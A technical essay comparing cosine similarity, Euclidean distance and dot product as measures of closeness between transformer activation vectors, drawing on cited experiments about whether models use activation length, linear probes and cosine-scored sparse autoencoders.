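# Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and dot product for comparing neural network activations

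## Activation vectors and the three measures

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and outputs another list. The list a layer produces for one input, or for one piece of an input, is an activation vector. A single number in it rarely means much on its own, so researchers compare whole vectors. Activation vectors that lie close together are some evidence that the network treats their inputs as similar.

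The dot product, the Euclidean distance and the cosine similarity are three common ways to define how close two activation vectors are. All three are computed from the same few sums over coordinates, but which of several vectors is nearest to a given one can depend on the measure.

### Vectors inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector for each one. The number of coordinates, d, is the width of the model; *LLM Basics*, a forum post for newcomers, gives 768 for the smallest models and 4096 for larger ones. Each token then has a running vector, its residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, processes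 each token separately. At the end, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. "The layer 12 activation" usually means the residual stream after layer 12 has added its part, but papers also compare neuron outputs, so it helps to check which is meant.

In most models a normalization step rescales the residual stream before attention or the MLP reads it. The original transformer used LayerNorm, which works across the d coordinates of a single token's vector:

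LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the average of the coordinates, σ² is their variance, and ε is a tiny constant (about 0.00001) that prevents division by zero. The vectors γ and β hold learned scales and shifts, one per coordinate, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of μ, found comparable performance on several tasks and cut running time by 7% to 64% depending on the model. Their version is RMSNorm:

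RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use RMSNorm. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) points out that LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result, apart from the learned parameters, on a vector whose coordinates already average zero.

"Centering" can refer to two operations with different effects. Some papers, including *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026), use it for LayerNorm's subtraction of μ, the average of a vector's own coordinates, from each coordinate. In work on similarity measures, it usually means subtracting the average vector of a whole dataset.

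The norm, or length, of x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. RMSNorm first divides x by RMS(x), which equals ‖x‖/√d. This keeps the direction of x and sets its norm to √d, about 27.7 for d = 768 and exactly 64 for d = 4096. Multiplying by γ then stretches some axes more than others. If ε is neglected, the length of the output can therefore depend on the direction of x but not on its original length.

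The parts of the model that read these vectors work with dot products. In attention, the model computes a query vector for the token it is updating and a key vector for each token it can draw on. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their number of coordinates, determines how much information flows from the key's token to the query's. Each MLP neuron takes the dot product of its weight vector with the normalized residual stream and adds a constant. Each token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row in the unembedding matrix, which holds the output weights. The model never computes a Euclidean distance in this standard design, which is why *LLM Basics* advises newcomers to picture token vectors as directions with a size attached.

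### The definitions, and a case where they disagree

For two vectors a and b with d coordinates each, and with θ for the angle between them:

- The dot product is a·b = a₁b₁ + … + a_d b_d, which equals ‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ.
- The Euclidean distance is ‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a_d − b_d)²).
- The cosine similarity is cos θ = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖).

Two activation vectors count as close if their dot product or cosine is large, or if the distance between them is small. The cosine lies between −1 (opposite directions) and 1 (same direction), with 0 for a right angle, and is undefined if either vector is zero. The dot product can be any real number.

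Take the vector q = (2, 0) and look for its nearest neighbour among three candidates, with the winner in each column in bold:

| Candidate | Dot product with q | Cosine with q | Euclidean distance from q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | **20** | 0.71 | 12.8 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | **1.00** | 1.5 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 0.89 | **1.0** |

The vector most similar to q is different under each measure. (10, 10) has the largest dot product with q because it is so long, even though it points 45 degrees away. (0.5, 0) has the highest cosine similarity because it points in the same direction as q, though it is only a quarter as long. (2, 1) has the smallest Euclidean distance from q, at 1. The dot product of q with itself is only 4, so by that measure (10, 10) is five times as similar to q as q is to itself. This makes no sense for a measure of resemblance, but it is reasonable for an attention score, where a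 long key is one way for a token to get more weight.

### Equal lengths remove the disagreement

The disagreement comes entirely from length. To see why, expand the squared distance. Each term (aᵢ − bᵢ)² equals aᵢ² + bᵢ² − 2aᵢbᵢ, and summing over the coordinates gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b

If both vectors have norm 1, the first two terms add up to 2 and the dot product is just cos θ, so

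‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

Schubert (2021) gives this derivation in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*. For vectors of norm 1, a larger cosine always means a smaller Euclidean distance, so a search with either measure returns the same neighbours in the same order, as Bouhsine (2026) explains in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*. The dot product also gives the same results because it equals the cosine for these vectors.

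If we divide each vector in the example by its norm, the query becomes (1, 0), and its Euclidean distances to the rescaled (10, 10), (0.5, 0) and (2, 1) are 0.77, 0 and 0.46. The candidate (0.5, 0), which also becomes (1, 0), now ranks first under all three measures, followed by (2, 1) and then (10, 10).

Nothing depends on the norm being 1. If all vectors share some norm r, the squared distance is 2r²(1 − cos θ) and the rankings still agree. For a single query the condition is weaker still, because ‖q‖ is the same in every comparison: the three rankings agree as soon as the candidates have equal norms, whatever the length of the query. (Comparing pairs that involve different queries does require equal norms throughout.)

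One practical difference that remains is rounding error. Software often computes distances from the expanded formula because dot products are fast. When two vectors are nearly identical, that formula subtracts nearly equal numbers, and the result loses most of its accurate digits. Schubert therefore recommends working with cosines directly where possible.

### What leaves each measure unchanged

The coordinates of an activation vector depend on choices that may have nothing to do with meaning, such as the overall scale of a layer or the location of the origin. It helps to know which changes in these choices affect each measure.

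| Change to the vectors | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all of them together | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply all of them by the same c > 0 | Times c², same ranking | Same | Times c, same ranking |
| Multiply each by its own positive number | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Add the same vector to all of them | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Rescale single axes by different factors | Changes | Changes | Changes |

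Rotating all the vectors together changes none of the three measures, because they depend only on lengths and angles. Scaling all the vectors by the same positive factor preserves how each measure ranks pairs of vectors, but a threshold such as "distance below 5" has to be rescaled too.

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance differ in the rows on shifts and individual lengths. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves Euclidean distance unchanged, because the shift cancels in the differences aᵢ − bᵢ, but it can change cosine similarity, which depends on the angle at the origin. Adding (10, 10) to every vector in the example changes the cosines of the three candidates with q to 0.996, 0.998 and 0.999. The candidate that was originally (2, 1) moves from second to first by cosine, and the three are almost indistinguishable. A shared mean in real activations can have the same effect.

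The rescaling in the last row can change the results of all three measures. For example, multiplying the second coordinate of every vector by 10 turns (2, 1) into (2, 10), at distance 10 from q, so (0.5, 0) becomes the nearest by Euclidean distance. Cosine's sensitivity to this rescaling underlies the objection that cosines between some learned embeddings are arbitrary, but Euclidean distance is sensitive to it too.

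### Which of them obey the triangle inequality

A mathematical distance satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y), which means that going from x to y through z is never shorter than going straight. Fast search methods rely on this. If x is far from z and y is close to z, then y must be far from x, so a search for points near x can skip y without computing d(x, y).

Euclidean distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but its square does not. In Schubert's example, which uses the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The dot product is not a distance. The usual "cosine distance", 1 − cos θ, also violates the inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it is 1 between the outer two and about 0.29 between each neighboring pair, for a total of about 0.59. Two other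 functions of the cosine do satisfy the inequality, the angle θ itself and √(2 − 2 cos θ), which is the Euclidean distance between the vectors after each is divided by its norm.

Schubert also works out what two cosines imply about a third:

cos(x, y) ≥ cos(x, z) · cos(z, y) − √((1 − cos²(x, z)) · (1 − cos²(z, y)))

If activation vectors x and y both have cosine similarity 0.9 with a third vector z, their cosine similarity with each other is at least 0.62. If both have cosine similarity 0.7 with z, the lower bound drops to about −0.02, so x and y may be at right angles. A researcher therefore can't conclude from similarities of 0.7 with z that x and y are similar to each other.

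1 − cos θ can violate the triangle inequality, but whether this matters depends on the procedure. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, present a tool that clusters activation vectors by linking every pair closer than a threshold and raising the threshold until everything is connected. They write in an appendix that the method needs distances that satisfy the triangle inequality (though they also allow any "valid dissimilarity measure"), but their default is 1 − cos θ. This does little harm because the order in which clusters merge depends only on how the pairs rank by distance, and 1 − cos θ ranks them the same way as the angle does. The clusters are the same and only the threshold values differ. However, a search index that relies on the triangle inequality to skip candidates could miss true neighbours if it used 1 − cos θ.

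### What unrelated vectors score

Whether a cosine of 0.2 is low depends on the cosines of unrelated vectors. In high dimensions those are very small, so 0.2 can be high by comparison.

Isotropic vectors favour no direction over any other. If we draw two at random, divide each by its norm, and rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and since all axes are equivalent, each square averages 1/d. The cosine averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768 and 0.016 for d = 4096. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore less than three standard deviations from zero when d = 768 and more than six when d = 4096.

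Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the distribution of the angle θ between random vectors in d dimensions. Its density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), which peaks at 90 degrees, and after rescaling it is close to a normal curve from about d = 5 upward. They also derived how large the largest cosine in a collection gets, which matters when searching for the most similar pair. 10,000 random vectors form about 50 million pairs, and by their limit law, the largest cosine is near 0.20 for d = 768 and near 0.09 for d = 4096. So a best match of 0.2 from a search over 10,000 vectors of width 768 could be chance, while the same value for one pair chosen in advance would be more than five standard deviations from zero.

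The baseline of zero holds only for vectors that scatter evenly around the origin. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) shows that if the coordinates are independent and uniform between s and t, the cosine of two random vectors converges to ¾(1 + st/(s² + st + t²)) as d grows. This limit is zero for a range symmetric about zero, such as −1 to 1, but 0.75 for coordinates between 0 and 1, even though the vectors are unrelated. Unrelated activations from a layer whose outputs are never negative can similarly have a high cosine, so the layer's cosines need a baseline computed from random pairs of its own activations.

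### Does cosine escape distance concentration?

In high dimensions, the distances between random points cluster around a single value, so the nearest point is hardly nearer than the farthest. People often cite this effect, called distance concentration, as a reason to prefer cosine similarity. Athreya and Rosen use this argument to defend cosine as the default in HOLE, writing that Euclidean distances concentrate whereas cosine similarity "remains stable regardless of dimensionality".

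For vectors of norm 1, cosine similarity has no advantage over Euclidean distance in high dimensions. Schubert calls the supposed advantage a "myth". The squared distance is 2(1 − cos θ), so if the cosines bunch up, the distances do too, by an amount the formula determines. For random vectors with d = 768, the cosines have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.036, while the distances have mean close to √2, or 1.41, and standard deviation 0.026. With d = 4096, the two standard deviations fall to 0.016 and 0.011. Comparing relative spreads can make cosine look better, since at d = 768 the standard deviation of 1 − cos θ is 3.6% of its mean and that of the distance is only 1.8%. But this factor of two comes from squaring the distance, which adds no information.

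Simulations in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) support this. They used sets of 500 points drawn from seven distributions in between 2 and 10,000 dimensions. With the coordinates standardized to mean zero and variance one, the standard deviation of the cosine fell roughly as 1/√d, as did the standard deviation of the distance as a fraction of its mean. The relative contrast, which is the gap between the farthest and nearest points divided by the distance to the nearest, also shrank rapidly.

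His formula for Euclidean distance even implies a small advantage for vectors that keep their lengths, because their distances vary more. For standard normal coordinates at d = 768, the distances vary by about 2.6% around their mean, against 1.8% after the vectors are divided by their norms. Dividing by the norms removes the differences in length, which account for half of the variance in the squared distance. The extra spread is of no use with random points, since they have no structure to find.

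It is less clear how much this should worry someone who works with real activations. Lopez Fune interprets the shrinking spread as a loss of power to discriminate, and success in his simplified retrieval test, which also used synthetic vectors, did fall with dimension. But a narrower spread among unrelated vectors also makes related inputs easier to detect if their cosine stays the same as the width grows. A cosine of 0.5 is 14 standard deviations above chance at d = 768 and 32 at d = 4096. The theory also assumes independent coordinates, whereas trained networks produce strongly correlated ones, so their activations behave like data of much lower dimension than d.

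Athreya and Rosen appeal to concentration again for ResNet-50, an image classifier, where they call cosine the more discriminative measure for activations with 2,048 coordinates. Cosine may separate the classes better, but concentration can't be the reason. If the activations had equal norms, cosine and Euclidean distance would put every pair in the same order and produce the same clusters. Any advantage of cosine therefore comes from ignoring the norms, which helps only if they carry little information that distinguishes the classes.

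## Does a model use the length of its activations?

Whether a similarity measure should count length depends partly on whether the network uses it. In a transformer, the normalization steps remove a vector's length from the input to the layer that reads it, but length still affects how far later layers can turn the vector. Experiments that alter only the length have found effects ranging from almost none to large.

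### Length that a layer can't see

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) writes out the usual design. If h is a token's residual stream before a layer, the layer computes

a = Attention(Norm(h))

m = MLP(Norm(h + a))

and passes on h + a + m, where Norm is LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Suppose we double h and leave the other tokens alone. Norm(2h) is practically the same as Norm(h), so the attention block outputs the same a as before. But the residual stream is now 2h + a instead of h + a. The old content weighs twice as much against the new, and the MLP in the same layer already reads a different direction.

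A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Let two tokens have the vectors (2, 0) and (8, 0), which look identical after normalization, and let a block add (0, 3) to each. The results are (2, 3) and (8, 3). The short vector has turned by 56 degrees and the long one by only 21, so their cosine similarity has fallen from 1 to 0.81. A difference in length has become a difference in direction, which the next block can read. In general, an addition u at right angles to h turns it by an angle φ with

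tan φ = ‖u‖ / ‖h‖

so for small angles, doubling the norm halves the turn.

Length should therefore matter less in deeper layers. Early in the network, many layers have yet to add to the vector. After the last layer, nothing more is added and the final normalization removes the vector's scale, so doubling its length there leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged.

The direction of very long vectors does seem hard to change. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) examines massive activations, which are extremely large values that appear in a few tokens' vectors at one particular layer. The norm and direction of these vectors are much the same whatever the input, and they stay nearly constant through the middle layers. The vectors' length explains this constancy if later blocks add vectors of ordinary size to them, though those blocks may also add unusually small ones.

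The vectors of ordinary tokens also get longer. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, an Alignment Forum post, found growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL. Over that model's 48 layers this compounds to a factor of about 8, so an addition of fixed size would turn the vector only about an eighth as far at the end as at the start. Blocks can compensate by adding longer vectors, but they don't always. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that in Llama 3.1 70B the layers' contributions drop sharply relative to the residual stream near the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) found that, across models of different depths, the total angle through which a token's vector turns levels off as layers are added. In a variant that limits norm growth, the total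 angle kept rising roughly in proportion to depth.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) disputes that this growth is a defect. Across 16 pre-trained language models, the learned scales in the normalization steps also grow from layer to layer in a regular pattern, which the paper interprets as a code for depth. Its method lets the residual stream grow even more and still reaches a lower loss than the alternatives tested. Whichever view is right, much of a vector's length reflects the layer it came from, so differences in norm between layers give little information about the inputs.

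### Length and confidence

Some neurons near the output affect the predictions mainly through the norm. They write large vectors along directions of the unembedding matrix that have almost no direct effect on any logit. This lengthens the final vector, so the final normalization divides everything by a larger number.

Suppose the logits depend only on the first coordinate, and a neuron adds (0, 4) to the final vector (3, 0). The norm rises from 3 to 5. After division by the norm, the first coordinate is 0.6 instead of 1, so every logit shrinks by 40%. If two tokens' logits originally differed by 2, the more likely token goes from 7.4 times as probable as the other to 3.3 times. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident.

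*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports neurons of this kind, called entropy neurons. Forcing one to a higher activation sharply increased the LayerNorm scale and made the predictions more uncertain, mostly without changing the tokens' ranking. In some cases the predictions became less uncertain, so the mechanism may be more complicated. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found similar neurons in LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides a useful control by examining GPT-2 models with LayerNorm removed. The same neurons are still there, but fixing their outputs at an average value hardly changes the loss.

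So a transformer can use length to regulate its confidence. This is only a weak argument against cosine similarity, because the neuron also changes the vector's direction. The cosine between (3, 0) and (3, 4) is 0.6, the same factor by which the logits shrank.

### Rotations and rescalings of equal size

One can compare how much length and direction matter by changing each separately and measuring how much worse the model performs. The changes need to be comparable in size, but there is no obvious way to equate a 10-degree rotation with a 10% increase in length. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, solved this by moving the vector the same Euclidean distance δ in both cases.

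For a rescaling, they multiplied h by

α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

with the sign chosen at random. For a rotation, they picked a random direction at right angles to h and turned h towards it, keeping the norm fixed, by

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

This is the earlier distance formula for vectors of equal norm, solved for the angle. For a vector of norm 20 and δ = 5, the rescaling multiplies it by 0.75 or 1.25, and the rotation turns it by 14.4 degrees.

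Their main model was Pythia-410M, a small language model with 24 layers, LayerNorm and activation vectors of 1,024 coordinates. In layers 8 to 15, these vectors have norms of about 15 to 25. They disturbed every token's vector at each of these eight layers while the model processed 281 sentences from Wikipedia, and measured the increase in loss, which is the average negative log probability the model assigns to the correct next token. Without any disturbance, the loss was 4.107.

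| Displacement δ | Rotation angle at norm 20 | Loss added by rescaling | Loss added by rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9° | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 5.7° | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 14.4° | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 29.0° | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 44.0° | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 60.0° | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 |

At δ = 1, rotations of about 3 degrees cut the typical probability of the correct token by 31%, while rescalings of about 5% cut it by less than 1%.

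The table's rows for small displacements are more informative than those for large ones, so the shrinking ratio further down doesn't show that length becomes as important as direction. A model that gave all of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. Rotations with δ = 10 already push the loss above 11, so the model has little predictive ability left for larger rotations to damage. At the largest displacements, rescaling can also change a vector's direction. Vardhan and Teja note that δ has to be smaller than the norm and say that norms of 15 to 25 satisfy this, but a vector of norm 15 rescaled with δ = 20 can be multiplied by −1/3, which reverses it.

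Even there, the displacements are equal only at the moment of intervention. With δ = 5, the rotated vectors were 35.9 away from the undisturbed ones by layer 15 and 123.8 away by the final layer, compared with 12.7 and 38.9 for the rescaled vectors. If the network passed the eight displacements on unchanged, and they were independent, they would add up to about √8 × 5 ≈ 14 at layer 15. The distance for rescaling is close to that, while the distance for rotation is about 2.5 times as large. This would be expected if changing a vector's direction alters the layers' outputs but changing its length does not.

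### The reversal on grammar

Vardhan and Teja got the opposite result when they tested grammar. They used 200 pairs of sentences from BLiMP, a set of grammar tests. In each pair, only one sentence has a verb that agrees with its subject ("the dogs run" against "the dogs runs"), and the model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. The model's accuracy was 89.5% before any disturbance. With δ = 5, rescaling lowered it by 20.4 percentage points and rotation by 1.6. With δ = 10, rescaling lowered it by 33.5 points and rotation by 12.4.

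Oddly, rotations that added 3.757 to the loss, making the correct next word about 43 times less probable, left agreement almost intact. This may be partly because the test compares the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences, so damage that lowers both equally doesn't affect the result. That wouldn't explain why rescaling does so much harm.

Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's grammatical structure, which a model would need to know to find the subject. The correlation between norm and depth was 0.142, and it fell to 0.036 after rescaling and 0.126 after rotation. This is weak support, because the original correlation accounts for only 2% of the variance. The larger drop after rescaling is also weak evidence, since multiplying norms by random factors would weaken their correlation with anything, while a rotation doesn't change them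 where it is applied.

They also tried to trace the damage by running the disturbed model with some internal outputs replaced by those from an undisturbed run. Restoring the attention outputs undid 28.4% of the loss damage from rotation and 15.2% of that from rescaling. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15 undid 13.7% of the damage from rotation and 29.9% of that from rescaling. So about 70% of the damage from rescaling remained even when those layers received undisturbed inputs. That fits the two-dimensional example, in which the blocks add the same vectors as they would have without the disturbance, but to a vector of the wrong length.

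It is unclear how far these results generalize. The experiments used five random seeds and rotated activations in random directions, whereas real activations may differ mostly along directions that matter more to the model. The gap in loss between rotation and rescaling was even bigger in the larger Pythia-1.4B, with a ratio of 56.8 at δ = 2. The ratio was 32.7 in OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, but restoring attention in that model helped more with rescaling than with rotation. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, the main result reversed, and rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation.

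Vardhan and Teja think the type of normalization is the likely cause, but scale could also explain the difference. If TinyLlama's activation vectors are much shorter than Pythia's, a displacement of 2 could shrink some of them to almost nothing or reverse their direction. A fairer comparison between models would set δ as a fraction of the norm.

### Swapping lengths and directions between tokens

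Equal displacements are useful for measuring sensitivity, but real activations don't vary equally in length and direction. As part of an argument for using cosine in sparse autoencoders, Naihin and Stambler (*Size Doesn't Matter*, 2026) swapped length and direction between the activations of real tokens in Qwen3-8B. They drew 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts at each of three layers. In one condition, they kept an activation's length but gave it the direction of its pair. In the second, they kept its direction but gave it the length of its pair. They measured how far the model's output probabilities moved using KL divergence.

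In Qwen3-8B, exchanging the directions of activations changed the output 219 times as much as exchanging their lengths. The ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560 across the three layers and grew with depth, as expected if length matters only through what later layers add to the activation. Qwen3-8B uses RMSNorm, so this is also evidence against taking the TinyLlama result as suggesting that RMSNorm generally makes models more sensitive to length.

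The factor of 219 depends heavily on how similar the norms were before the swap. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured the norms of the last prompt token three quarters of the way through seven models. In the six Llama and Qwen2.5 models, the standard deviation was only 6% to 9% of the mean. Suppose two tokens have norms 100 and 110 and directions 60 degrees apart. Giving the first token the other's norm moves its vector by 10, but giving it the other's direction moves it by 100. Some of the difference in output therefore comes from the direction swap moving the vector further.

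In a second test, Naihin and Stambler changed the norm much more, multiplying a token's norm by factors between 0.5 and 5. Replacing the token's direction with a random one did only 2.2 times as much damage as this rescaling at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. They also mention a ratio of about 10 for patching direction rather than norm at layer 18, so the ratio varies with the set-up. Their claim that the norm is a quantity "the model does not read" holds for the immediate input to each block but is too strong for the whole network, at least at layer 9.

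For someone choosing a similarity measure, the swap is arguably the more relevant test, because they will be comparing real activations with their natural spread of norms. That spread depends on the model and on which tokens are included, so it needs checking first. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all the prompt tokens instead of taking only the last, the standard deviation of the norms rose to between 100% and 479% of the mean, mostly because the first token can have an enormous norm. In Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation was 53% of the mean even for last tokens.

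### What a probe can decode and what the model uses

Researchers can also use linear probes to test whether length carries information. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label, such as whether a film review is positive, from a weighted sum of its inputs. Aparin and Gaintseva trained separate probes on the raw activation vector h, the unit vector h/‖h‖ and the length ‖h‖ alone. The labels concerned truthfulness, toxicity and, in two datasets, sentiment.

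Averaged over the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the probes were right 81.4% of the time on raw vectors, 81.4% on unit vectors and 51.9% on norms alone. Discarding the norm never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. Gemma gives the strongest evidence because its norms vary so much, yet its norm-only probes still scored between 47% and 52%. A linear probe on the norm alone can only apply a threshold, so it would miss a concept that made vectors either very long or very short. For these concepts, though, comparing only directions loses almost no information that a linear classifier could use.

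The norm is slightly more informative about grammar. Vardhan and Teja trained probes to recognize a word's part of speech. The probes were right 82.3% of the time with full vectors, 81.6% with only directions and 29.7% with only norms, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Their layer-by-layer results show a larger gap between full vectors and directions, with averages of 91.6% for full vectors, 79.9% for directions and 26.1% for norms.

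These accuracies don't show whether the model uses the information, because a probe is a separate classifier, trained afterwards, and can pick up a pattern that no later layer responds to. For example, the norm might differ between nouns and verbs only because some words are more frequent. A property may also affect the computation without encoding any of the labels a researcher has tested. Only an intervention, such as a rescaling or a swap, can show that the output depends on length.

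In Aparin and Gaintseva's own steering experiments, length had an effect that one would not have predicted from the probes. In steering, researchers push activations towards a concept's direction to change the model's behaviour. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each vector until its cosine with that direction reached a target, then multiplied it by a factor β. With a target of 0.7, the model's perplexity on ordinary text (the exponential of its loss) was 152 times its normal value at β = 1 and 84 times at β = 1.2. Lengthening the vectors by 20% almost halved the perplexity but changed the measured effect on the concept by only 1.4 percentage points. With a target of 0.1, β made almost no difference.

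They suggest that a longer vector has more room for information besides the concept. The architecture allows a simpler explanation. Rescaling doesn't change what the next block reads, so β can only act by changing the weight of later additions relative to the steered vector. If those additions are poor because the blocks read heavily distorted input, reducing their weight may help. A model whose perplexity is 84 times normal is badly broken, so this result concerns activations far from any the model would produce by itself.

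## Scoring vectors of different lengths

Euclidean distance and the dot product depend on vector length, whether or not the network uses it, while cosine similarity ignores it. When norms differ a lot, the choice of measure can change which vectors are nearest neighbours and how well a single direction identifies a concept.

### Splitting distance into length and angle

The expanded form of the squared distance, ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖cos θ, mixes length and angle together. Adding and subtracting 2‖a‖‖b‖ separates them:

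‖a − b‖² = (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2‖a‖‖b‖(1 − cos θ)

The length part, (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)², is zero if the norms are equal. The angle part is zero if the vectors point the same way. The angle part is also proportional to the product of the norms, so the same angle adds more to the squared distance between two long vectors than between two short ones.

Suppose a has norm 10. A vector of norm 50 in the same direction is at Euclidean distance 40 from a, entirely because of its length. A vector of norm 10 at right angles to a differs only in direction and is closer, at distance √200 ≈ 14.1. Even −a, which points in the opposite direction, is only 20 from a, closer than the parallel vector. Cosine similarity and the dot product both rank the parallel vector as most similar to a and −a as least similar.

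How much the length part matters depends on the ratio of the norms. The table gives the angle at which the length and direction parts are equal. At larger angles, direction contributes more to the distance than length does.

| Ratio of the norms | Angle at which the parts are equal |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5.5° |
| 1.5 | 23.6° |
| 2 | 41.4° |
| 5 | 126.9° |
| Above 5.83 | None, length always contributes more |

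The norms of the last-token activations from the Llama and Qwen2.5 models described earlier varied by less than 10%, so Euclidean distance will rank most pairs much as cosine does. If the sample includes first tokens with very large norms, distances to those tokens will mostly reflect their norms.

Euclidean distance also tends to rank short vectors as closer. Unrelated vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the squared distance between them is close to ‖a‖² + ‖b‖². For a fixed a, the nearest of many unrelated vectors is then the shortest. The zero vector is 10 away from our a, and another vector of norm 10 is nearer only if it points within 60 degrees of a. A few short vectors can therefore be neighbours of many unrelated queries.

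### Long vectors in dot products, short vectors in cosines

For a fixed query, the dot product ranks each candidate b by ‖b‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between b and the query. A candidate of norm 50 within 78 degrees of the query scores higher than any candidate of norm 10, even one that points in exactly the query's direction. Long vectors that point away from the query get large negative scores, so long vectors tend to occupy both ends of the ranking. If norms reflect something incidental, such as word frequency, the ranking partly reflects it too.

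Cosine similarity ignores length, so it gives a tiny vector the same score as a long one in the same direction. Both (10, 0) and (0.01, 0) have a cosine of 1 with the query (2, 0). Adding an error of (0, 0.01) to each hardly turns the long vector, but it turns the short one by 45 degrees and lowers its cosine to 0.71. An error of norm n at right angles to a vector of norm s turns it by arctan(n/s), so the cosines of vectors much shorter than the error are close to random.

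The difference between two similar activations can be a very short vector, and so can the output of a layer in which very few neurons fire. The residual stream of an ordinary token is unlikely to be that short. Where short vectors may occur, it makes sense to report norms alongside the cosines or to drop vectors below a minimum norm.

### Cosine scores in a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide a practical test of whether length should count. An SAE reconstructs an activation vector x by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a feature, has an encoder vector w, which determines how strongly the feature fires on x, and a decoder vector, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction when the feature fires. Researchers hope that features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as "this text is in French".

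A standard SAE scores each feature by the dot product of w with x, keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If one token's vector is twice as long as another's in the same direction, all of its dot products are twice as large. Naihin and Stambler argue that this is the wrong score for models that normalize activations before reading them. They replaced it with

score = eᵇ · ‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, w) + c

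where the SAE measures x from a learned origin and also learns the exponent a, the scale eᵇ and an offset c for each feature. With a = 0 the score is a rescaled cosine. With a = 1 it is a rescaled dot product with a w of norm 1. They tried one version in which all features share a single a and b, and another in which each feature has its own.

They trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 features each. The selection step pools the scores from a batch of tokens and keeps an average of 80 per token, so tokens compete with each other for places. To test whether features match concepts, Naihin and Stambler picked the single feature that best predicted a label, such as the language of a text, and measured how accurately a classifier could predict the label from that feature alone. The results are averages over three training runs, and the probing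 figures also average over eight datasets:

| Score | Variance explained | Single-feature accuracy | Learned a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.770 | 0.667 | n/a |
| Cosine, shared a | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.258 |
| Cosine, separate a | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.076 on average |

The reconstructions were equally good by this measure, but single features of the cosine SAEs predicted the labels about 14 percentage points more accurately. The gain was largest for identifying languages, where accuracy rose from 0.644 to 0.99, and for programming languages. Without these two datasets, the version with separate exponents was still 9.1 points ahead.

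With an exponent of 0.258, making a vector ten times as long multiplies its score by about 1.8, whereas the dot product would multiply it by 10. Naihin and Stambler take the low exponents as confirmation that length is of little use, since training could have reached the dot product and didn't. But both versions started at a = 0, so training raised the exponents. At layer 27, the average of the separate exponents was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. No feature's exponent exceeded 0.5, but the average was still rising, and a run that started at a = 1 would be a better test.

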